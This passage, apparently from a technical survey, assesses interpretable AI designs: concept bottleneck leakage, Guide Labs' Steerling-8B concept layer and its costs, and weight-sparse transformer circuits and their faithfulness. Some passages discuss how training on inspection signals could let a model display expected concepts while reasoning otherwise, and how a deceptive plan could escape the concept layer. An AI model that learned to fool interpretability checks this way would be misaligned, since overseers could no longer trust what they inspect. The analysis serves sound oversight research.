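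The main drawback is the labelling. Radiologists had to provide 10 grades for each of the 36,369 X-ray examples, or about 364,000 in total. The bird data needed 112 labels for each of 11,788 photos, or about 1.3 million. However, labelling concepts can reduce the number of examples needed. A concept model trained on a quarter of the X-ray data performed about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. Some labels can also be missing without much loss of accuracy. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026), removing half the bird labels lowered the best model's accuracy from 72.4% to 70.8%.

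Another model can supply the labels, but the resulting model may be harder to correct. Park tested a "label-free" design on the small images in CIFAR-10. Its concept scores aren't yes-or-no values, so it is unclear what number to enter as a correction. The model's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8% after 50 simulated corrections.

### Information hidden in the scores

A concept score can contain more information than its name suggests, a problem known as leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data with every 4 and 5 removed. A second network then used only those two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. Both concepts were false for every image, so the second network should have been right 50%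 of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

The information was in the exact values. A 9 looks a little like a 4 and might score 0.04 on "is a 4", while a 0 might score 0.001. Both scores mean "not a 4", but the second network can learn that 0.04 suggests an odd digit. The first network had never been trained to tell odd from even, so leakage can happen without joint training.

Joint training can make the problem much worse. In another experiment, the model had to predict whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but it had named concepts for only the first two. If exactly one of those is positive, the answer depends on the third number. Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The true concepts allowed an AUC of at most 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999 by encoding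 information about the third number in its scores for the two concepts. Anyone reading those scores would have misunderstood why the model gave its answers.

If the best possible accuracy from the true concepts is known, a higher accuracy reveals leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by this excess, which would be 19 percentage points for the digits. The measure misses leakage in a model that stays below the limit. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried to predict each concept from the scores of the others. For unrelated concepts the AUC should be 0.5, but each of the two named scores predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75. The test is harder to interpret for birds, because a black crown and a black throat often occur together anyway.

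A third check is to round the scores to yes or no and see whether accuracy drops. Rounding is also the simplest remedy. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), it brought accuracy on uninformative concepts down to about 50%, the correct level. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) says that these "hard" concepts by definition cannot leak if the concept network is trained separately. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about the data. Even at one bit per concept, 112 concepts can carry up to 112 bits.

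### What the remedies do to accuracy

Park measured the effect of rounding on accuracy, in per cent, and proposed a new model that also uses yes-or-no concepts.

| Images | Concepts | Unrounded scores | Yes-or-no concepts | Park's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 112 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 72.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 143 | 69.6 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 892 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 40.0 |

Rounding lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points, and Park's model gained back more than that. It learns typical combinations of concepts, such as an all-black bird, so correcting one concept also updates the others. After five corrections, it named 96.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.8% for the ordinary yes-or-no model. The 96.9% figure is optimistic because Park, following Koh and colleagues, gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, so each correction is partly a clue to the species.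 The comparison also lacks an opaque network, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the bottleneck loses in total.

Other remedies penalise leakage during training. Ordinary training requires a score to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their penalty pulls the score towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, which leaves less room for the score to encode anything else. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a related penalty reduces leakage and raises accuracy on three image benchmarks, closing much of the gap to opaque models.

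No penalty can supply information that the concepts lack. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) trained bird models with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage reached 47.6% accuracy, while one with 500 extra unnamed values reached 73.3%. The paper concludes that some leakage is necessary whenever the concepts are incomplete, and that it can be benign if training also rewards correct predictions after a person has corrected every concept. The leaky model weighed the named concepts much as the other model did, but nearly 26 points of its accuracy came from information that nobody can read.

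People are also unlikely to correct every concept. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) tested partial corrections on bird models with 50 concepts and the same training reward. The concepts were corrected one at a time in random orders. In 91.2% of those orders, the predictions were worse at some point than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for corrections that increase the loss cut this to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. The harm was usually small, but a doctor who corrects one concept still can't assume that the prediction will improve.

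### Why language is different

Transparent models lose little accuracy when people have already described the problem in named quantities that contain nearly all the relevant information. The people who design a table do this when they choose its columns. Radiologists had done it for the knee X-rays, because they use the same concepts to grade arthritis. The developer then mostly has to do extra work, and loses a few points of accuracy where the newest opaque models are better. With 22 concepts for 200 bird species, by contrast, the developer had to choose between a large loss of accuracy and a mostly unreadable model.

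Text has no such columns. An additive model could give every word a score, such as −1 for "not" and −2 for "bad", but then "not bad" would score −3, worse than "bad". Adding a term for that pair fixes only one phrase, and the meaning of a sentence can depend on words many pages earlier. A language model also has to predict the next token in texts on every subject, so no list of concepts is likely to be complete. The experiment with 22 bird concepts is therefore a better guide than Rudin's results on tables to the problems of building a concept layer into a language model.

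## Building language models that predict through named concepts

Guide Labs announced the release of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, in February 2026 (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). Nearly all the evidence about it comes from the company. Its layer of named concepts is just before the output and contains more than 33,000 concepts, compared with 112 in the largest bird models. The list is still incomplete, so the layer also passes on information that nobody has named.

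### A library of concepts

Nobody had a list of concepts for text in general, so Guide Labs had other AI models write one. A language model read 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents and tagged each one with its topics, purpose and tone, producing 14 million different tags. A program grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters of similar meaning and discarded about 17,000 clusters that a language model judged incoherent. The language model then named the rest. Merging near-duplicates left 33,732 labels, which a smaller model applied to all 11 billion passages in the training text.

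About 33,600 of the labels describe subject matter. Another 80 or so describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups and 8 are relevant to alignment. The library is therefore much better suited to identifying what a text is about than to detecting whether the model is pursuing an unwanted goal.

Guide Labs also tested the concepts and their names with people. Nine annotators saw the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, without its name. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second test with 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words. The AI-written names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators. The naming is therefore good, but some of the concepts may not be coherent. The labelling is less reliable. On passages the labelling model had not seen,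 an automated judge rated its labels 2.94 out of 5 for relevance on average, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

### Splitting a word's score

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, it learns to predict randomly hidden tokens from the rest of a text. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in each block over several steps. Guide Labs chose this design partly because the model learns to treat the marker for a hidden token as missing information. Researchers can then estimate how much a word in the prompt matters by comparing it with that marker.

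For each position in the text, the main part of the network produces a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state, h. An ordinary model computes each possible token's score directly from h. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + r.

Each named concept has its own vector of 4,096 numbers and an activation between 0 and 1. The part k is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its activation. The part u is the same kind of sum for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns without labels. The part r is whatever is left after k and u. In the finished model, k includes only the 32 strongest named concepts at each position, and u includes only the 128 strongest unnamed ones.

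The score of an output token y is then

score(y) = k · W(y) + u · W(y) + r · W(y),

where W(y) is the list of output weights for that token, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Since k and u are sums over concepts, the score breaks down into one contribution per concept plus one from the remainder.

Suppose that the hidden state has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the weights for the word "risk" are (1, 2).

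| Part | Activation | Vector | Share of h | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Investing" | 0.8 | (2, 0) | (1.6, 0) | 1.6 |
| "Danger" | 0.5 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.4 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| Remainder | | | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.8 |
| Total | | | (2, 1) | 4.0 |

Switching off "danger" lowers the score of "risk" from 4.0 to 3.0. This divides the odds of "risk" by e, or about 2.7, relative to any word that "danger" doesn't affect.

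Guide Labs gives a real example in which a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contributed most to the opening of the model's reply were "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Retail Speculative Trading". These concepts identify the topic of the reply but don't explain why the model later recommended spreading the money.

### Four losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses.

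The first is the usual loss for predicting hidden tokens.

The second is a concept loss, as in a concept bottleneck. Here a label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the program calculates the probability that it occurs at least once. If the activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, that probability is

1 − 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.928.

The loss is low if the passage has the label and high if it doesn't.

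The third, the reconstruction loss, keeps the remainder small by training the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever part of h the correct labels don't account for. The fourth penalises correlation between k and u, so that the unnamed concepts don't duplicate the named ones.

Two other training measures address problems that the losses don't solve. One randomly blanks out some of the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it. To limit leakage, the other replaces some of the predicted named concepts with the correct labels before the model predicts a token. In a trial with a smaller model, Guide Labs phased out this replacement early. The match between the concepts' names and the words they promoted fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, but the model predicted text just as well, so benchmarks alone would not have revealed the problem.

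### Whether the concepts explain the answer

Training a model to match concept labels might only make it look interpretable. *Steerling-8B*, a short forum post, raises this objection to the February release and calls the method an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. The model could learn to display the expected concepts while reaching its answers in some other way.

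The exact sum partly addresses this objection. If someone lowers a concept's activation in the layer and leaves the other parts alone, every score changes by exactly the amount the sum predicts, which a probe does not guarantee.

However, the three parts always add up to h because the remainder is defined as h − k − u. Unless someone edits a concept, the scores are the same as they would be without the layer. Anyone could split an ordinary model's hidden state in this way using made-up concepts. In the example above, renaming "investing" as "gardening" leaves the total at 4.0. The split is informative only to the extent that training has given the concepts the right meanings and kept the remainder small.

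Guide Labs reported in June that the named and unnamed concepts together supply 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. In February, it had reported that deleting the remainder from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But training without a remainder did much more harm, so the company kept the remainder. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending to a passage, was about 31% without the remainder and 36% with it. Guessing would give 25%.

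That trial is hard to reconcile with an earlier paper, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025). The paper reported that a version of the layer that passed on only k + u had learning curves that almost overlapped those of ordinary models. Other differences between the two versions may explain the conflict, but the company's own trial is a reason not to apply the earlier result to the current design.

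A high percentage can also mislead, because the choice between two words depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose the model has to complete "13 × 17 =". The concept "arithmetic" adds 3.2 to the scores of both 221 and 231, while the remainder adds 0.8 to 221 and nothing to 231. Concepts supply 80% of the score for 221, but the right answer scores higher than 231 only because of the remainder.

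The concepts may also be hard to interpret. Guide Labs acknowledges that leakage could make a concept's name incomplete. The unnamed concepts have no description until somebody works one out. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* does this by looking at which words each concept promotes most.

The biggest limitation is that the sum covers only the last step. It starts from the concepts' activations, and the 32 layers that compute them are as opaque as those in any other language model. If those layers contained a deceptive plan, the sum would show which topics favoured each word of the resulting text, but it might not reveal the plan.

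A steering experiment suggests that the model's earlier layers don't always work with the named concepts. Guide Labs added a concept's vector to the hidden states in those layers to see whether the model would write about that concept. At first, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers added their vectors. The company attributes this to the model never having seen such changes in training, and it later trained the model to respond to them. Between the two versions of the model, the average presence of the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2, and text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06 on the same scale.

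### The cost at equal compute

The layer has only 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, so it requires little extra compute. The compute formula in the Guide Labs report implies that the layer increases compute per token by about 31% for a network of 200 million parameters, but by less than 4% for Steerling-8B. The layer's effect on capability also depends on whether the constraint makes predictions worse.

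To measure this, the company trained next-token models and diffusion models with and without the layer. The table gives the exponents from the power-law fits and the floors from a second set of fits.

| Type of model | Exponent, ordinary | Exponent, with concepts | Floor in nats, ordinary | Floor in nats, with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 | 1.86 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 2.66 | 1.94 |

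Guide Labs concludes that interpretability adds "a small fixed offset" to the loss. However, if the gap were a fixed percentage, the exponents in each row would be equal, and they are not. Taken at face value, the fits imply that the gap shrinks by about 2% of the loss for every tenfold increase in compute for next-token models, and by about 4% for diffusion models.

Both kinds of model had training budgets of 10^19 and 3 × 10^19 operations. The June report plots the losses without listing them, but those of the diffusion models can be roughly estimated. For models with the layer, the plain power law that predicted 2.25 nats for Steerling-8B can be extended to smaller budgets. For ordinary models, the scale of the plot suggests a loss of about 3.4 nats at 10^20 operations, and their exponent gives the losses at the other budgets.

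| Compute (operations) | Ordinary diffusion model (nats) | With concepts (nats) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 3.84 | 4.28 | about 8 |
| 3 × 10^19 | 3.62 | 3.96 | about 5 |
| 10^20 | 3.40 | 3.63 | about 3 |

These multipliers are very uncertain. If the estimate of 3.4 nats is off by 0.1 in either direction, the first multiplier could be from 4.5 to 14 and the second from 3 to 9. The next-token models also seem to have a substantial gap. The lowest loss marked on the plot's axis is 2.6 nats for the ordinary models and 2.8 for those with concepts, even though the largest budget for the models with concepts was three times as high. So at these budgets, the penalty for predicting through concepts is probably not small.

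It is also probably not typical of larger models. The library has the same number of concepts at every size, so it takes up most of the parameters in the smallest networks, where it is used poorly. Guide Labs says that this raises the loss of the smallest models with concepts and makes their curves too steep. The same bias may explain the lower floors, because a curve fitted to losses that start artificially high and fall quickly tends towards a floor that is too low. Taken literally, a lower floor would mean that a large enough model eventually predicts text better because of the constraint, which is hard to believe.

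The floors are also poorly measured. In the August version of its report, Guide Labs gives 90% intervals of 1.52 to 1.93 nats for ordinary next-token models and 0.49 to 1.59 for those with concepts, so the intervals overlap. For diffusion models, the estimated floor depends on how the researchers estimate the loss. Four methods applied to the same ordinary diffusion models gave floors from 1.9 to 3.4.

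If the bias explains all of the difference between the exponents, the underlying gap could be constant. If it explains only part of the difference, the gap shrinks with scale, and if the bias is larger than the difference, the gap grows. The measurements cover too narrow a range to tell, and Steerling-8B lies far outside it. The budgets Guide Labs lists for these runs go from 6 × 10^18 to 3.09 × 10^20 operations, a factor of about 52, although it describes the measurements as spanning three orders of magnitude.

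When extrapolated to the compute of Steerling-8B, the two fits for ordinary diffusion models predict different losses. The power law, with the same rough starting point, predicts about 2.4 nats, and the fit with a floor predicts more than 2.66. The measured loss was 2.72, so the layer could raise the loss at this size by about 0.3 nats, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 11, or by almost nothing. Training an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on the same data with the same compute would test this directly, but Guide Labs does not report such a model.

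### The cost on benchmarks

The company has no matched model, so it compares Steerling-8B with other developers' open models. The last column of this table leaves out the two mathematics tests.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven benchmarks | Average of the five that are not mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
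| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the other models' average of 57.8. It beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall, but only because of its results in mathematics, which the company emphasised in a final phase of training. On the other five tests it comes last. LLaDA is perhaps the most informative comparison because it is also a diffusion model of the same size, and it scores 10 points higher overall with about twice the compute. But the two models had different training data, so the concept layer may not explain the gap.

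Mistakes unrelated to concepts also affected the result. Late in the main training run, the program hid up to 80% of the tokens on average, which left the model little context. Guide Labs blames this for a fall of about a quarter in the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The final phase returned to an average of 50% and more than reversed the fall, but an ordinary model trained with the better schedule from the start might have done better still.

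### Interpretability at larger scale

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that explanations improved on all four measures as models grew. Larger models identified the labelled concepts more accurately and kept the named and unnamed concepts further apart. More training text improved the match between a concept's name and the words that concept makes more likely. With a fixed amount of compute, training a larger model means using less text, so no single combination of the two is best on every measure.

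Measurements of small models predicted three of the four results for Steerling-8B fairly well. For example, in the August version from Guide Labs, the predicted contribution of concepts is 91.5% and the actual contribution is 87.6%. On the fourth measure, the separation of named from unnamed concepts, Steerling-8B did better than predicted. But all four measures describe the concept layer and none examines the computation beneath it, so they don't support a broader claim that larger models are easier to understand.

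### Other interpretable architectures

Steerling-8B is one of the hybrid designs that let some information bypass the named concepts. Gao and colleagues describe these side channels as trading some fidelity for capability. CB-LLM, another hybrid language model, uses adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from its unnamed channel, so that the model has to get that information from the concepts. Steerling-8B's penalty on correlation serves the same purpose.

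Codebook features need no labels. The network learns a fixed set of vectors and must represent each hidden state as a combination of a few of them. People still have to work out what each vector means, and Gao and colleagues note that the published results cover only relatively small models and few tasks.

*Prototype Transformer* changes how the network combines information from different positions in a text. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. The new design gathers information through learned vectors called prototypes, and the computation only doubles, so it could need less compute than an ordinary model to run on long texts. Some prototypes came to represent nameable concepts, such as "woman", without labels. The paper reports that the design scales well with model and data size compared with baselines,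 and performs well on GLUE, a set of language tests. These trends are encouraging, but calculating a compute multiplier requires the losses at equal compute.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace more of the network's basic operations. Instead of fixed weights, they use curves that people can plot, much like those in an additive model. According to research that Gao and colleagues cite, these networks often take much more computation, train unstably and perform worse than standard networks as the model or its input grows.

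B-cos language models are a less drastic change, because developers can adapt an existing model and train it further. An ordinary neuron whose weight vector has length 1 outputs the length of its input times the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. A B-cos neuron raises the size of that cosine to a power B and keeps its sign. For an input of length 2 at 60 degrees to the weights, the ordinary output is 2 · 0.5 = 1, and with B = 2 it is 2 · 0.25 = 0.5. An input of the same length that lines up exactly with the weights gives 2 in both cases. Training therefore pushes the weights to line up with the patterns that matter for the task.

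For any given input, the whole B-cos calculation amounts to one set of weights on that input. This explanation covers all the layers, whereas the sum in Steerling-8B covers only the last step. Gao and colleagues list reduced expressivity and less efficient training among the main drawbacks of this broader family of designs. The explanation also shows only how much each input word counted. For the question about savings, it might show that "all" and "one stock" mattered most, but not how the model combined them to reach its advice.

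## Training language models with few connections

To see how a language model combines the words it reads, we have to follow the connections between its neurons, which is hard in an ordinary model because each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI removed nearly all of these connections by training small models in which most weights are exactly zero. They then looked for the circuit, or part of the network, that carries out each of several behaviours.

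### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and most have eight layers. They learned to predict Python code that larger models had written for the purpose. Training starts with an ordinary dense network, in which any weight can be nonzero. Each training step updates all the weights as usual, then keeps a fixed number of weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero.

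Suppose a matrix has four weights and the limit is two nonzero weights. If an update leaves them at 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the program changes them to 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. A weight that was set to 0 can become nonzero again. If the next update raises the third weight to 0.6, the program keeps it and sets the second weight, −0.5, to 0.

The limit tightens steadily over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the resulting models as having many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. Spreading a concept over many neurons, as in superposition, would use up scarce connections, so the limit favors giving each concept its own neuron.

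Where possible, the program also leaves every neuron at least four nonzero weights, because neurons with fewer tend to stop working. It limits how many activations can be nonzero at once, usually to a quarter. A separate dense table records how likely each token is to follow the one before it. People can read this table directly, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

### Finding the circuit for a task

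Even a sparse model has too many connections to read all at once, so the researchers looked for the part that performs a given task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string or working out whether a variable holds a set or a string.

Their pruning method works on nodes. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number in the hidden state. Each node gets a score between −1 and 1. If the score is above zero, the node stays in the circuit. Otherwise the program ablates it by fixing it at its average value over the training text. The model's weights don't change during pruning. Only the scores do, to minimise

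task loss + c · (number of nodes kept).

If ablating a node raises the task loss by 0.002, the node is worth keeping when c, the penalty per node, is 0.001 but not when c is 0.005. Whether a node is kept depends on whether its score is above or below zero, so a small change in the score usually has no effect. The program therefore uses a smooth approximation to calculate which way to move the score. The same set of nodes must be used for every prompt and every position in the text. Finally, a search finds the smallest number of nodes that still reaches a target loss. The team measured the size of the resulting circuit mainly by its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

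The results depend heavily on the pruning settings. The researchers ran 256 pruning jobs to tune these settings for each combination of model and task, and the first attempts were generally poor.

### Closing a string and counting brackets

A Python string must close with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that predicts the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The input layer marks single quotes in one channel of the hidden state and double quotes in another. Two neurons in the first layer turn these into a channel that detects any quote and a channel that distinguishes the two kinds. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector channel to find the opening quote and copies the other channel's value to the current position. The output layer then converts that value into the matching quote.

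For example, the second channel might be 1 at a double quote and −1 at a single quote. If the string opens with a double quote, the head copies the 1 past all the tokens in between, which raises the score of a closing double quote.

According to OpenAI, these edges can do the task without the rest of the model, and deleting them makes the model fail. This account simplifies the head by treating its query (the signal that determines what it looks for) as constant, and the team tested that simplification. Fixing the query at a constant over the whole range of training text raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. The simplification therefore loses about 18% of what the query contributes.

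Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit marks each open bracket, and an attention head averages the marks over all the text so far. A later layer predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. The average also depends on the length of the text, so the circuit should make mistakes. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15.

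| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| List within a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Long list within a list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets (wrong) |

The researchers predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit, then got the model to make them. Very long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. The long-list result is probably the paper's best evidence that a circuit can describe the complete model, because the prediction held for that model on inputs unlike those used for pruning.

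The bracket circuit is much less tidy than the one for quotes. Its main part has six channels and 283 edges, and the published diagram leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with 1,217 edges. The team could explain only part of how the model tracks a variable's type. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and copy the type back.

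### Smaller circuits, weaker models

On average across the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models with the same training loss. Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves this trade-off, perhaps because there are more possible connections to choose from during training. Training on more text lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger.

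But the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 survey. Steerling-8B has hundreds of times as many weights. Some concepts also remain spread over several nodes, and some nodes carry information in how active they are, so an explanation has to cover more than whether they are on or off.

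The tasks are also far simpler than the behaviour that people most want to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), pointed out that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves much more than two neurons and two attention channels. The researchers expect complex behaviour to need extremely large circuits, which people might need AI to interpret. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

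### Why the compute multiplier is 100 to 1,000

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. If the compute available to developers grew fourfold each year, sparse models would lag dense ones by about three to five years. Guide Labs found that the loss of ordinary next-token models scales with compute with an exponent of −0.06. At that rate, spending the extra compute on a dense model would lower its loss by 24% to 34%, though this estimate is rough because Guide Labs trained on different text.

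Much of the problem comes from the hardware. AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second with these circuits and about 60 trillion with its others. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered, so the chip must either multiply blocks that consist mostly of zeros or use the slower circuits. The team found the slower circuits worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

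To decide which weights to keep, the training program must also compute an update for every weight, including those currently at zero, so this part of the calculation remains dense. Many neurons stop working during training, which wastes compute.

The researchers think better software and training methods could reduce the multiplier considerably. But they argue that even a chip designed for sparse models couldn't match the efficiency of dense ones, because it would need space for wiring to send each weight to its own destination. They therefore consider training frontier models this way infeasible. They suggest building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and looking for the same patterns in larger models. They also suggest training a sparse model only on an important narrow subject, such as deception.

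Limiting the number of active neurons instead of connections seems to sacrifice much less capability. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. To test how readable the neurons were, it had a language model describe each one from the text that activated it most, then use the description to predict whether new examples would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50%.

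To reach that loss, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense one. More generally, loss was roughly proportional to

(number of neurons)^(−0.038) · (number active)^(−0.015),

so cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a network about 8^(0.015/0.038) = 2.3 times as wide. This is encouraging, but these neurons can still have dense connections, which leaves the problem of tracing how they affect one another. Korznikov and colleagues did find small circuits, with a median of 12 neurons, but each one covers only a single prompt.

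### Bridges to dense models

The OpenAI team also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. It trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their hidden states at each layer. Three extra losses keep the models aligned. One penalises translation errors. The other two penalise departures from the dense model's predictions when either model takes over from the other partway through, starting from the translated hidden state.

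A researcher can then find a meaningful channel in the sparse model, change its value, and translate the change into the dense model. In one test, the researchers took text with an open double quote and changed the channel for quote type to its single-quote value. After translation, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. In another test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, which had the expected but weaker effect.

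The researchers call these two tests preliminary, and they chose the channels by hand. The tests show that researchers can use the sparse model to locate a quantity the dense model responds to, but the dense model might compute that quantity in a different way.

### When the circuit is not what the model does

Pruning searches for a small set of nodes that performs a task well, but the model may use a different set. Drori repeated OpenAI's main experiment in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026) and found that the two sets can differ badly.

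Drori trained four two-layer models on simple stories. Three were sparse, with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, and one was dense, with 1.4 million. Drori compared their circuits on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "when leo ran to the beach," choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss, as OpenAI had found. On the question mark task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

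Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Nothing in the stories would teach this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit is larger, but a small circuit with a low loss doesn't prove that the model performs the task that way.

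A comment under the post suggests how this can happen. Suppose that after a male name, one node adds 5 to the score of "is" and another subtracts 5. They cancel out, so the full model never predicts "is". If pruning keeps the first node and ablates the second, the circuit predicts "is" with confidence. With thousands of nodes available, pruning can leave out whichever ones work against the answer it is optimized to produce.

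Pruning also changed what some nodes did. One node in a question-mark circuit distinguished questions from statements after pruning, but in the original model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. In a pronoun circuit, an attention head that originally attended to the name attended equally to every token after pruning. The circuit still worked because the nodes the head copied from responded almost only to names. Anyone reading the pruned circuit would have missed the step in which the original model finds the name.

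The most worrying result for an auditor is that many pruned circuits failed on prompts where the full model usually succeeded. The prompts used for pruning in the two-name task, such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", always had one male and one female name. A circuit could choose its answer from the gender of the first name, which is correct, or from the opposite of the second name's gender, which works only when the genders differ. The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they matched, so it couldn't have been relying on the shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the shortcut and almost always failed when the genders matched.

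One cause may be a step that rescales the hidden state to a standard size. Pruning removes most of what the nodes write to the hidden state, so the rescaling amplifies what remains, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the original model, the circuits became much larger. They handled matching genders better in one model but worse in another, so fixing the scale isn't enough.

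### What the criticism covers

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and that the results have little bearing on whether sparse training itself is promising. The method also differed slightly from the OpenAI team's. Drori set ablated nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, while the OpenAI team used averages. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuits found that way had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The long-list prediction for the bracket circuit still holds, because the researchers confirmed it on the full model.

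The comment that explains the nonsense circuit also proposes a remedy, ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of all of them. In the example with "is", an adversary would switch the second node back on and the prediction would disappear, so pruning would have to find a circuit that works whether that node is on or off. The adversary needs limits, such as having to choose the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it can exploit random noise to break faithful circuits too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses adversarial ablation in a related method that splits a trained model's weights into simpler components.

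A better measure of faithfulness may not settle the question either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that the worse of two circuits can score better on faithfulness, even when both are the same size and come from the same search method.

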